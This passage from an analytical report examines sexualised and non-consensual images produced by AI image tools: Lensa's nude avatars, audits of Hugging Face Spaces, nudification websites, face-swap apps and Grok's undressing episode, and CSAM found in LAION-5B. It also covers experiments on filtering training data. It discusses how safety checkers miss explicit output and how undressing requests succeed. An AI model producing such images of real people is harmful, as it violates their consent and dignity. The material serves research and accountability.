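Here $n$ is the number of pictures, $m$ is the number in each cluster, and $\rho$ measures how alike pictures in one cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). Suppose $\rho$ was 0.3, an invented but reasonable value. With 100 pictures in clusters of ten, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the batch provides only about as much information as 27 independent pictures. The interval then widens to roughly 7% to 34%.

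Even this wider interval describes only the copy of the model that Lensa trained for Heikkilä, and every other customer had a different copy. As evidence of how often Lensa undressed its female users, her test is a sample of one woman, or three with her colleagues. Three people in one office are too few to measure a difference by ethnicity, though the pattern among them is plausible because Heikkilä had found earlier that a search for "Asian" in the model's training data returned almost nothing but pornography.

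There was also a selection effect. Reporters began testing because users had complained, and someone who received 100 pleasant portraits had less reason to write about them.

Prisma's spokesperson described the problem as "sporadic sexualization", which could be accurate as a rate and still cover a very large number of pictures. Built In reported that the company had processed 431 million avatars. If only one in a thousand had been a nude, that would be 431,000 images.

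Prisma's chief executive, Andrey Usoltsev, told TechCrunch that nudes "can't be produced accidentally" and blamed "intentional misconduct", such as uploading nude photographs. Business Insider's *Lensa AI's owner says the company's face-changing tech can be tricked* (2022) reported his remarks alongside accounts from users who said they had uploaded no such photographs. One honest report of a nude generated without misconduct is enough to refute Usoltsev's claim, even without knowing how often this happens. Heikkilä, Snow and White each gave one, and it is unlikely that all three were mistaken about whether they were clothed in their photographs.

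### Did Lensa run the safety checker?

A spokesperson for Stability AI told MIT Technology Review that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed such pictures, so Lensa did not appear to have used it. The spokesperson inferred this from the portraits and did not mention having seen Lensa's code. Stability AI also had an interest in this explanation, because the alternative was that its own filter had failed.

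The inference is reasonable but not certain. Rando and colleagues had found that the checker missed some explicit images, and it might also have been less accurate on paintings and anime than on photographs. Still, 16 topless portraits in one batch would be a lot for it to miss, given that it had blocked a harmless picture of dolphins.

According to Kate Miltner's *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (2024), a study of 135 press articles about Lensa, the TechCrunch reporter gave a different explanation, writing that Stable Diffusion's filter was in place and that edited photographs somehow deactivated it. This is very unlikely, because the filter receives only the finished picture, so nothing in the uploaded photographs could switch it off.

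In the replies these outlets printed, Prisma did not say whether it had kept the checker. Usoltsev said the company had some content moderation and was "in the process of building the NSFW filter", which would blur any image it detected. The obvious reading is that Lensa had no working filter for nudity on its finished portraits, but Prisma could also have been replacing the original checker with something less crude. Customers who had paid for 100 portraits would probably object to finding black rectangles among them, especially if some of the blocked pictures were harmless.

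Computing costs are a less likely reason for leaving the checker out, since it adds very little to the work of generating a picture.

Prisma could easily have run a direct test by generating 100 portraits with one customer's retrained copy of the model and counting the nudes before and after the checker. No one published such a comparison. Outsiders couldn't run it on the copy that had generated Heikkilä's portraits because Lensa deleted each copy after use, which protected customers' privacy but also removed the best evidence about what had gone wrong.

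### The training data and Prisma's own choices

Prisma also blamed the training data. It told Polygon that Stability AI had trained the model on unfiltered material from the internet, so neither firm "could consciously apply any representation biases", and that AI was "holding a mirror to our society". Research by Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI at the University of Washington, partly supports this. She had found that CLIP associates women with sexual content and men with professions. But this defence is hard to reconcile with Usoltsev's, because a model that had learned from the web to depict women naked could produce a nude without any misconduct by the user.

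It also leaves out Prisma's own decisions. Ryan Steed, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Heikkilä that someone has to choose the data, build the model and decide whether to reduce its biases. Prisma did not choose the data, but it made at least four other choices.

One choice was which version of the model to use. In late November, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data with explicit images filtered out. Magic Avatars went on sale at about the same time, so Prisma could hardly have launched with the new version, but it could have considered switching later. The new version might have produced worse portraits, and switching would have meant adjusting all the styles again.

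Prisma also wrote the prompts and let them depend on gender. In a follow-up newsletter, MIT Technology Review suggested that the "male" setting had probably applied different prompts. If so, the white coats and the skimpy outfits came partly from words Prisma had chosen. Heikkilä's comparison can't separate the effect of those words from the effect of the model's own associations with "man" and "woman". Either way, the setting was Prisma's, and the company could have tested every style on a range of faces before selling it.

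Lensa's developer also chose how to screen photographs. Ulanoff found that the app could reject a selfie, yet it accepted Snow's childhood pictures and TechCrunch's faked nudes. Perhaps the screening looked only for a usable face. Checking uploads for nudity would have addressed the "intentional misconduct" Usoltsev complained of, but it would not have helped women who uploaded headshots.

For them, the most useful safeguard was an output filter, because it works regardless of why the model drew a nude.

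Miltner argues that the press was too lenient with the company. Almost half of the articles in her study discussed biased or sexualised pictures, but in her reading they blamed the model and its data almost exclusively and treated the harm as impossible to fix, so users who disliked their portraits could only stop using the app. She would have preferred a focus on "corporate policy and design choices". Her description is a little too sweeping, since Heikkilä, in one of the most influential articles in the collection, reported Steed's objection and blamed the app's developers for the difference between male and female avatars. Miltner is right on the main point, and the best evidence is that Prisma soon changed the app.

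### The changes of 13 December

TechCrunch published its test on 6 December. A week later, a day after Heikkilä's article, Prisma announced a new safety layer. According to the press release that Polygon quotes, the developers had adjusted several parameters of the model to make nudes less likely. If the model still produced nudity, a second layer would blur it in the finished portrait. Prisma told TechTarget that it had also updated its terms of use and privacy policy on 15 December.

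The company, though small, added two safeguards within about a week of the first critical articles, so it could presumably have added them before the launch.

The blur had a serious limitation, however, because like the safety checker it served the viewer's comfort and gave the person in the picture no say. The List describes a warning that the image "may contain sensitive content", after which users could choose to look anyway. Usoltsev had said in advance that opening or saving such a picture would be at the user's sole discretion. This was sensible for a woman who had uploaded her own selfies, because it spared her an unpleasant surprise and let her decide. But a man who had uploaded photographs of his former girlfriend could also decide to open and save the results.

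Polygon tested the app on the day of the announcement. Its reporter, who is Taiwanese and white, uploaded 19 photographs and received 100 avatars. None was nude, although one gave her cleavage she had not asked for. If the pictures were independent, which is again a generous assumption, zero nudes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

This may be a large improvement on Heikkilä's 16, but the two tests used different women and different photographs. Heikkilä's white colleague had received only a couple of nudes before the change, and TechCrunch's ordinary photographs had produced none, so a batch without nudes was possible under the old system too. To measure the new layer's effect, someone would have had to order portraits from the same photographs before and after 13 December, preferably for several people.

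### Lensa in 2025 and 2026

Lensa continued to offer Magic Avatars after their popularity faded. The Decoder's *Lensa's AI selfie app is back with new "Magic Avatars 2.0"* describes a later version, also based on Stable Diffusion, which offered dozens of new styles and could draw pets as well as people. Prisma Labs' *Lensa AI*, the app's page in Apple's store, still listed avatar packs in 2026, for $3.99 to $11.99.

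The basic procedure has changed little. Under Prisma Labs' *Lensa AI Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect in September 2025, the company still retrains a copy of Stable Diffusion for each order and then deletes it. It still asks for a gender, and people who select "female" receive "conventionally more feminine-like Avatars". But the app now needs only around five photographs, down from at least ten, which is convenient for customers but also makes it easier to collect enough pictures of somebody else.

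Lensa's age rules are now looser in some places than the requirement users had to confirm by ticking a box in 2022. The 2025 policy sets a minimum age of 18 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and 13 elsewhere. Apple's store page lists the app as suitable from the age of four.

*Is Lensa safe?* (Jennifer Pelegrin, 2026), an article for the VPN company ExpressVPN, summarises Lensa's current terms of use, which forbid people to exploit or harm minors, generate sexually explicit content or use the portraits for unlawful deepfakes. Users can report inappropriate results through the app. These rules cover the misuse that reporters warned about in 2022 more directly than "no nudes" did, but they depend on someone noticing a violation, and a person whose photographs an acquaintance has uploaded may never learn that the portraits exist.

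Prisma gives much less detail about its technical safeguards. It says in its FAQ that Lensa "introduced NSFW content moderation solutions", but doesn't explain what they check, whether users can still choose to see a blurred picture, or how often the system fails. The reporters' results can't be used to estimate the current failure rate, because Prisma has since changed the safeguards, the styles and the number of photographs. Measuring it would require new tests with more people and repeated orders from the same photographs.

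## Audits of image services and hosted models in 2025 and 2026

The reporters who tested Lensa each bought a few batches of portraits from that one app, while later researchers compared dozens of services at a time. They sent the same request to several models, used a program to scan the code of public demos, went through nudification apps screen by screen, and checked what developers had published about their safeguards. One group also set up its own image editors to see what strangers would ask for.

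### Image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and also runs Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in the browser. Visitors need no graphics card or technical skill, and many Spaces are free. The user who creates a Space writes its code and chooses its model, and is therefore its deployer. Hugging Face can supply the computers that run the model, in which case it is more than a host. There were 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

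In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested some of the models behind image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. On 25 June 2026, they identified the models that powered the Spaces Hugging Face ranked as most "relevant". They gave each of the top nine models a picture of a clothed woman, AI-generated so that no real person would be affected, and a plainly worded request to undress her. Seven of the nine models failed the test by returning an undressed version of the picture.

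AI Forensics' researchers chose the nine Spaces by Hugging Face's relevance ranking, which is not a count of users. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the web page that accompanies the report, nevertheless refers to the platform's "most widely used" Spaces, and several news stories described the nine the same way. The researchers present the result as a test of what the models can draw, and it doesn't show how many of the Spaces would have blocked the picture before a visitor saw it.

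One request is enough to prove that a model will undress someone, but it is much weaker evidence that the two models that passed will not, because the researchers did not try other wordings.

To check whether Spaces had filters, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 kinds of generative task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video and look for any moderation of inputs or outputs. Only 3% of these Spaces had an output filter, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan put the number of Spaces in this review at nearly 500 in a letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. That would make the 3% about 15 Spaces.

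The 3% is therefore a share of popular image and video demos of many kinds, not of the nine models in the other test. Some of these demos may have had little need for a nudity filter. Others may send their requests to an outside service with its own filter, which a reading of the Space's code could miss. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may also have misread some of the code. These caveats probably don't change the overall finding much, because even if the true share with a filter were five times as high, 85% of the Spaces would have none.

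The few Spaces that checked their images typically used Stable Diffusion's error-prone safety checker. Nearly four years after its release, it was still the checker hobbyists were most likely to use, presumably because it is free, small and easy to add.

### Hugging Face's reply and the automated test

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. The company responded to the findings in WIRED, and Hassan's letter repeats the main points of that response. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the issue. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked which technical limits had prevented such filtering or scanning. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the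 matter to the European Commission and two national authorities, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes the program, which looks for Spaces that can undress an arbitrary person. It checks whether the result is sexual and whether it still shows the face from the original photograph, because an explicit picture of someone who doesn't exist is not NCII. A Space fails if both are true.

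Bouchaud and Faddoul argued that Spaces can be moderated, which some people had said was impossible because each one runs whatever code its author wrote. They noted that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending at the time used the same toolkit, Gradio, and that other programs can operate almost any Gradio app automatically. They ran their prototype at least several days after Hugging Face learned of the problem and found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images.

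They also concede several weaknesses. The program needs a cut-off for how similar two faces must be, and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A nudity detector misses pictures that sexualise or degrade a clothed person, which some users had asked for. If a model can already draw a celebrity, there may be no uploaded photograph to compare with the result.

The prototype considerably weakens Hugging Face's position. The company had said that it couldn't watch every request and every picture, but the prototype doesn't require that. It tests a Space in advance, with a picture the tester has chosen, and the host can then remove the Space or require a filter. The tests would need repeating, since authors can change their code at any time. Still, Hugging Face could be right about scanning every output and have no good reason not to test its most prominent image editors.

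### Websites that sell fake nudes

Nudification apps leave out safety filters and advertise what they can produce without them. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic study of several such services, examined 20 websites. The researchers started with 24, found through non-profit organisations and web articles, but four had gone offline by July 2024, when they made their final visits.

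They used the application walkthrough method, in which a researcher goes through a service as a new customer would, from the home page to trying to delete the account, and records each step. Two researchers examined the first ten sites separately to check that their classifications matched. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

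The researchers uploaded no photographs because they thought it would be unethical to give such sites a picture of anyone, including themselves or a celebrity. Their results therefore describe what the sites advertised, and some sites may have delivered less.

Eighteen of the 20 sites advertised automatic undressing. One pasted the person's face onto another body, and one passed the photograph to a human "expert" who used AI tools. Nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Nineteen sites specialised in women. Twelve used "girl" or "girls" for the people in the pictures, and two used phrases such as "your girlfriend".

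Half of the sites stated somewhere that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but none verified it. Gibson and colleagues point out that the pornography industry has ways of verifying consent, such as identity documents and manual review of uploads. The drawback is that the company then holds sensitive documents. Only seven sites required the person in the photograph to be an adult, and they mentioned this only in their terms of service. Six never asked whether the user was an adult.

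On the 19 automated sites, an undressed image cost an average of 31 cents under the cheapest paid plan, with a range from 6 cents to a dollar. Lensa's smallest pack had cost 8 cents a portrait. The human expert charged $20 an image. Eight sites produced a free sample but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid.

Seventeen sites accepted cryptocurrency (the paper's discussion section gives 16, apparently a slip), and five accepted nothing else. Four offered discounts of 10% to 20% for paying with it. But eight sites took PayPal, seven took credit cards, and 12 let people log in with Google accounts, so well-known companies were helping the sites operate, knowingly or not.

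Gibson and colleagues see an opportunity in this. They cite earlier research on a spam network that could be shut down because all its profits passed through three banks. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because a nudification site that loses PayPal can send its customers to cryptocurrency, which most of the sites already preferred. But the sites that took cryptocurrency relied on payment gateways to make paying with it easy for beginners, and those gateways are companies that regulators can approach.

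Eight of the sites also had affiliate programmes, which pay promoters a share of what new customers spend. The six that published the share offered between 25% and 50%. Five sites sold other businesses access to their system for $20 to $299 a month, which let resellers open new sites under their own names. Twenty websites may therefore run on fewer than 20 systems, and closing one website does not necessarily stop the system behind it.

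Which models these sites use is harder to establish. Gibson and colleagues report that many of the sites referred to being built on open-source models, but the researchers couldn't inspect the servers and give no count. Kamachee and colleagues connect dozens of nudification apps with the tools that developed around Stable Diffusion after 2022. The connection is plausible, since open models made such sites much cheaper to start. But software for undressing women in photographs was spreading from 2017, years before Stable Diffusion, so a nudification app can't be assumed to run on it, and the share that does is unknown.

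### Face-swap apps that don't advertise nudity

An app can offer the same ability without mentioning it. Face-swap apps put one person's face on another person's body, and people mostly use them for jokes. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) collected 420 apps from Apple's and Google's stores and tested the 155 that worked and let users supply both pictures. Most of the others had no face-swap feature, offered only ready-made bodies, had disappeared from the store or crashed.

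For each app, the researchers tried four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each consisting of a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin, because nudity detectors are less accurate for some groups than for others. When an app returned only a vague error message, which could have come from a filter or a fault, the researchers repeated the swap with clothed pictures. If that worked, they assumed a filter had blocked the nude swap and counted the app as safe.

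Even so, 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against nude images. The rate was 80% for Apple's store and 59% for Google's. Most of the apps had no specific rule against nudification in their terms of service. None described itself as a nudification app, so the stores would not have caught any of them by searching descriptions for words like "undress". The stores would have to test the apps, as the researchers did, which is slow by hand but not difficult for companies the size of Apple and Google.

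These apps show how common it is for developers of ordinary products to skip the filter. Prisma was criticised for this in 2022, and three and a half years later it was still the usual practice among apps of this kind. The apps are not evidence about Stable Diffusion, since they may use much older and simpler methods.

### Grok, a closed model with weak controls

This kind of abuse does not require open weights. Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on computers that the company controls. Its video generator was deliberately set up to allow sexual content, which is unusual for a leading closed system.

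In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues compared this generator, Grok Imagine, with open-weight video models by counting mentions in six Reddit forums, three for explicit material and three for ordinary AI art. They divided each model's share of mentions in the explicit forums by its share in the ordinary ones, so a value above 1 means that a model is mentioned disproportionately often in the explicit forums. Grok scored 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan 2.x, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

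A month later, users of the social network X discovered that Grok's image editor would undress women in photographs posted there. They didn't have to find a special website, pay for credits or upload anything, because the photographs, the editor and the audience were all on X. Kamachee and colleagues report that Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 images an hour for the same episode, but they describe the images as non-consensual intimate imagery, a narrower term than "sexualised". A picture of a woman in a bikini might count as sexualised but not as intimate imagery. Both papers took their figures from other sources and mention them only in passing, without explaining how the images were counted or what qualified. Both figures are also hourly peaks, so multiplying either by 24 would overstate a day's total. The two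 estimates are of the same order of magnitude, thousands of images an hour.

Qiwei (2026) cites a stronger finding from a January 2026 AI Forensics report, that people used Grok mostly to undress others without their consent. This is very unlikely to be true if all uses are counted, since Grok also answers questions and writes text. It is more believable if it covers only the pictures people requested in public, which are the ones outsiders can see.

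The company later put the image-editing function behind a paywall, according to Daffalla and colleagues. This probably deterred many casual users, and payments make accounts easier to trace, but a paywall by itself does not stop paying customers from making the same requests. The more important advantage of a closed system is that the company can change the editor for everyone at once, with no older copies left in use.

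xAI's competitors had stricter controls. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress someone, as Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes.

Whether a model's weights are open and whether a service filters its pictures are thus two separate questions, and examples exist for all four combinations:

| | Service runs filters or refuses | Service has weak filters or none |
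|---|---|---|
| **Closed weights** | ChatGPT and Gemini | Grok's image editor in late December 2025 |
| **Open weights** | Black Forest Labs' own hosted version of FLUX.1 Kontext; the 3% of audited Spaces with an output filter | Most of the audited Spaces |

The table covers services, not models run on home computers. It leaves out nudification websites and face-swap apps because outsiders don't know for certain which models most of them run.

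### What developers of video models disclose

The main public evidence of what a developer did before releasing a model is the developer's own documentation, because a service's behaviour reveals little about it. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed this documentation for the ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face in October 2025. They looked for any mention of four precautions: removing explicit material from the training data, altering the trained model to suppress it, testing for it, and releasing the model in stages. They also checked whether the licence mentioned NCII.

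The documentation for only four of the ten models, Wan 2.x, CogVideoX, Cosmos and Mochi 1, described any of the technical precautions. Each had less than a paragraph about filtering the training data. Only NVIDIA's Cosmos had a longer passage on safeguards added after training, and only CogVideoX mentioned testing. None described a staged release. Five licences referred to NCII in some way, but the documentation for four of those models described no technical precautions. For LTX-Video and SeedVR2, the researchers found nothing in any of the five categories.

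None of the developers reported testing what their model could do after fine-tuning. This is the most serious gap, because many of the models people use to make explicit videos are fine-tuned versions. A test of the original model doesn't measure how much work it would take to make that model produce something else.

A developer may have taken safety measures without describing them in its technical report. The researchers read only English-language documents, and several of the companies are Chinese. They wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing but didn't specify how much. A company that had invested heavily in safeguards could easily have said so in a reply.

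A documented safeguard can still work poorly. In its report on Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it scored all of its training data for explicit content and filtered the data by score, but it doesn't give the threshold or the amount of material removed. Wan 2.x still became one of the most popular models for explicit video, so the filter was apparently either too lenient or too easy to undo by fine-tuning. The report has too little detail for outsiders to tell which, or for other developers to learn from it.

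### Requests from real users

In most of these audits, a researcher decided what to ask or what to look for. That is a good way of finding out what a service allows, but it can't reveal how often people use it for abuse. The number of abusive images that a service produces in a week is roughly

$$H = N \, q \, f$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $q$ is the share that ask for a sexual image of a real person who hasn't agreed to it, and $f$ is the share of those requests that succeed. An audit with chosen requests gives some idea of $f$. A service with no filter at all may produce few such images because hardly anybody visits it, and a service that blocks 99% of attempts may produce many because millions do.

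Bouchaud and Semenzin tried to estimate $q$ by setting up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. For a week, they recorded each visitor request and returned an error message instead of generating an image. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

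Of these requests, 73% were sexual. The others were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture (about 61% of all requests). Of the people targeted, 95% were women. The model classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, as targeting a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so the typical target was not a celebrity.

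The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces, because theirs were not marketed for sexual content.

The 73% could also be too high. Gemini and ChatGPT handle ordinary edits, so a little-known Space may attract an unusually large share of people whom those services have refused. The error message may also have led users to reword a request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so the 1,081 requests could have come from far fewer people.

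The 61% also only approximates $q$. The researchers say it is unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real, and a request doesn't show whether the person had consented. They also give no error rate for the classifier, which matters most for the figure on minors because age is hard to judge from a photograph. Even with generous allowances for these problems, a large part of the demand was for sexual pictures of people who were not famous.

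Outsiders have only rough substitutes for $N$. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic NCII had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Some of those visitors will have made no pictures, and others hundreds.

Requests chosen by auditors also don't show users' motives. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) draws on requests for deepfakes and on online discussions, and concludes that control and power are more fundamental motives than sexual gratification. A common aim was to humiliate the target by posting the picture publicly.

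## Experiments with training data: removing explicit images before training

Filtering the training data affects every copy of a model, even those people run at home. OpenAI used it for DALL·E 2, and Stability AI used it for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Researchers have since studied the effect by counting what people made with filtered and unfiltered models, and by training new models on datasets that differ only in which images were removed.

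### LAION-5B and its explicitness scores

The first Stable Diffusion models learned from LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, together with the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures for people who can't see them. It used CLIP to discard pairs in which the text and the picture clearly didn't match.

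Each entry also has a few predictions about the picture, including an explicitness score. As *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) explains, LAION trained a classifier that takes CLIP's vector for a picture and returns a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). A developer picks a cut-off and trains only on pictures that score below it. For example, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes an experiment on LAION-Pop, a small selection from LAION-5B, in which more than 90% of the pictures scored below the cut-off of 0.2. A lower cut-off removes more nudes, but also more swimwear, paintings and medical pictures.

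Because the classifier works from CLIP's vectors, it can repeat CLIP's errors, such as associating women with sexual content. It also does not check the captions. *Into the LAIONs Den* found that many pictures with low scores had hateful or aggressive captions, and recommends checking both images and captions.

### CSAM in the collection

People who worked with LAION-5B had suspected that it contained CSAM, but nobody had measured how much. Searching for such material is illegal for most people, even with good intentions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to search without looking at the pictures, and published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

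Thiel described the method to Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most explicit and sent the image links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each picture, computed a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing, and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches.

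The team then looked for more images by using the CLIP vectors that come with LAION-5B to find the entries closest to the confirmed pictures. In one segment of the collection, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The team ran these through PhotoDNA as well, and used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images not yet in any database. It also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

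The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The real number was almost certainly higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were dead, and those pictures may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel cautiously estimated that the total was 30% to 50% larger, but his gut feeling was two to five times.

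Most of the CSAM the team found scored above 0.9 for explicitness, so even a very lenient cut-off would have removed it. But the team began its search among the highest-scoring images, which makes this share look larger than it would in a random sample.

Even 3,226 images are only about one in 1.8 million of the collection. The Stanford report says they likely had some influence on Stable Diffusion, but notes that the model could combine "the concepts of sexual activity and children" without them, having learned each from other pictures. It also warns that repeated copies of the same abuse image reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. A case study on Thorn, published by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI (2024), describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a uniquely high risk because its training data included both CSAM and a mixture of explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures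 of minors. Deleting the known CSAM leaves that mixture in the training data.

LAION-5B also contained non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Thiel mentions nude selfies of people who probably never wanted them distributed and whose ages nobody could tell from the picture. No database of fingerprints exists for most such images, so the amount of NCII is harder to measure.

### The cleaned release of August 2024

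LAION took its collections offline when the Stanford findings came out. It pointed out that the collections held only links and that it had filtered them before release. Thiel agreed that LAION had tried, but thought some of its keywords made little sense, because they were legal terms that neither abusers nor a machine-learning model would associate with such pictures. If LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation while compiling the collection, it could have removed every image already in the databases.

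LAION's files were stored in a system that records every change, so deleting a few thousand links from the collection afterwards would have created a public list of exactly those links. Thiel therefore wanted any future version to differ substantially, for instance by excluding explicit pictures or pictures of children.

LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024 in two versions, "research" and "research-safe", after working with the Canadian centre, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for CSAM. According to 404 Media, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, fewer than Stanford's 3,226, but most of Stanford's were suspected images without outside confirmation.

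The new release did not affect models already trained on the old one. Stanford had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures, and Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024 (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024).

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a natural experiment

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on pictures from LAION-5B that scored well for beauty, after removing adult content with LAION's classifier. The training data for versions 1.x had no such filter. Users could download either for free, and there is evidence of their choices on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing fine-tuned models and the pictures people make with them.

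Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three common words for explicit content and got at least 179,345 hits for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 128 for 2.x. The first figure is a minimum because the site shows at most 100,000 results per search, and one search reached that limit. The totals may also count some pictures more than once, because the same picture can appear under more than one word. Neither problem comes close to explaining the difference.

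They also counted fine-tuned models that Civitai labels as explicit, and found 37,075 for 1.x but only 186 for 2.x. It would be easy to conclude that filtering cut explicit use by more than 99%. But people made far fewer models of any kind with 2.x. Dividing the explicit models by the reported ratio of explicit to other models gives the approximate number of others:

| Generation | Explicit models | Explicit models per other model | Other models (calculated) | Explicit share of all models |
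|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x (2022) | 186 | 0.20 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 | 41% |

The gap between 1.x and 2.x then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186}\approx 199\approx 81\times 2.45$$

Version 1.x had about 81 times as many ordinary models as 2.x, and its ratio of explicit to ordinary models was 2.45 times as high. If 2.x had had as many ordinary models as 1.x and kept its own ratio, it would have had about 15,000 explicit models. That is 59% fewer than 1.x had, a large reduction but much smaller than 99%.

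Either number could be misleading. Filtering may have caused part of the general unpopularity, so 2.45 may understate the effect of filtering. Kamachee's team quotes a Reddit user who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Hobbyists who stayed with 1.5 for that reason probably kept making add-ons for it, which gave other users a reason to stay too.

However, Stability AI made other changes in version 2.0, including a different text encoder. Another user complained that the model was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as explicit content. Someone making deepfakes of actresses would have disliked its poor depictions of celebrities even if it had drawn nudes perfectly. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model or the community's preferences may have contributed.

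The filter didn't completely remove the model's ability to produce nudity either. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1 still produced some nudity when tested on a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke inappropriate pictures. Stability AI had loosened the filter for 2.1, so this did not test the strictest version.

SDXL followed in July 2023, and explicit models made up a larger share of its fine-tuned versions than they had for 1.x. Kamachee's team believes that Stability AI had resumed training on explicit images after the complaints about 2.0. If so, the natural experiment would be more convincing, because explicit use would have fallen when the filter was added and risen when it was removed. But SDXL's technical report gives no details about explicit training data. If the main evidence that Stability AI dropped the filter is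 the large amount of explicit material people made with SDXL, that material can't also be used to show what effect dropping the filter had.

People who disliked 2.0 could keep using 1.5, so the comparison is little help in estimating the total amount of abuse. It is more useful for understanding what happens to a filtered model when an unfiltered one of similar quality is available for free.

### Wan 2.1: filtered and still popular

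Alibaba's video model Wan 2.1 became a leading base for explicit video even though the company had reported filtering its training data. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard.

Either a lenient cut-off or Wan's popularity could explain this. Wan was widely used for ordinary video too, so people had good reason to put effort into fine-tuning it, whereas hardly anyone used Stable Diffusion 2.0 for any purpose. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially with so little known about one of the filters. Separating them requires training the same model several times and changing only the data.

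### One model, seven collections

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on seven versions of an image collection, with the share of unsafe images ranging from zero to 9.6%. The original collection contained 7.94 million AI-generated images. An image classifier, LlavaGuard, marked 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, using nine categories that included nudity and sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm.

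Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe results. On the full-sized collections, the share of unsafe pictures rose with the share in the training data and then levelled off:

| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

With harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, which is roughly the classifier's own error rate. A company that tests a model only with everyday requests would therefore see no benefit from filtering.

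To find out whether the number of unsafe pictures or their share of the collection matters, Friedrich's team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million instead of eight million. The unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When the team shrank the collection to one million but kept the share at 1.2%, the unsafe output didn't change significantly. At these sizes, then, the share matters, and removing a given fraction of the unsafe pictures works about as well for a collection of eight million as for one million.

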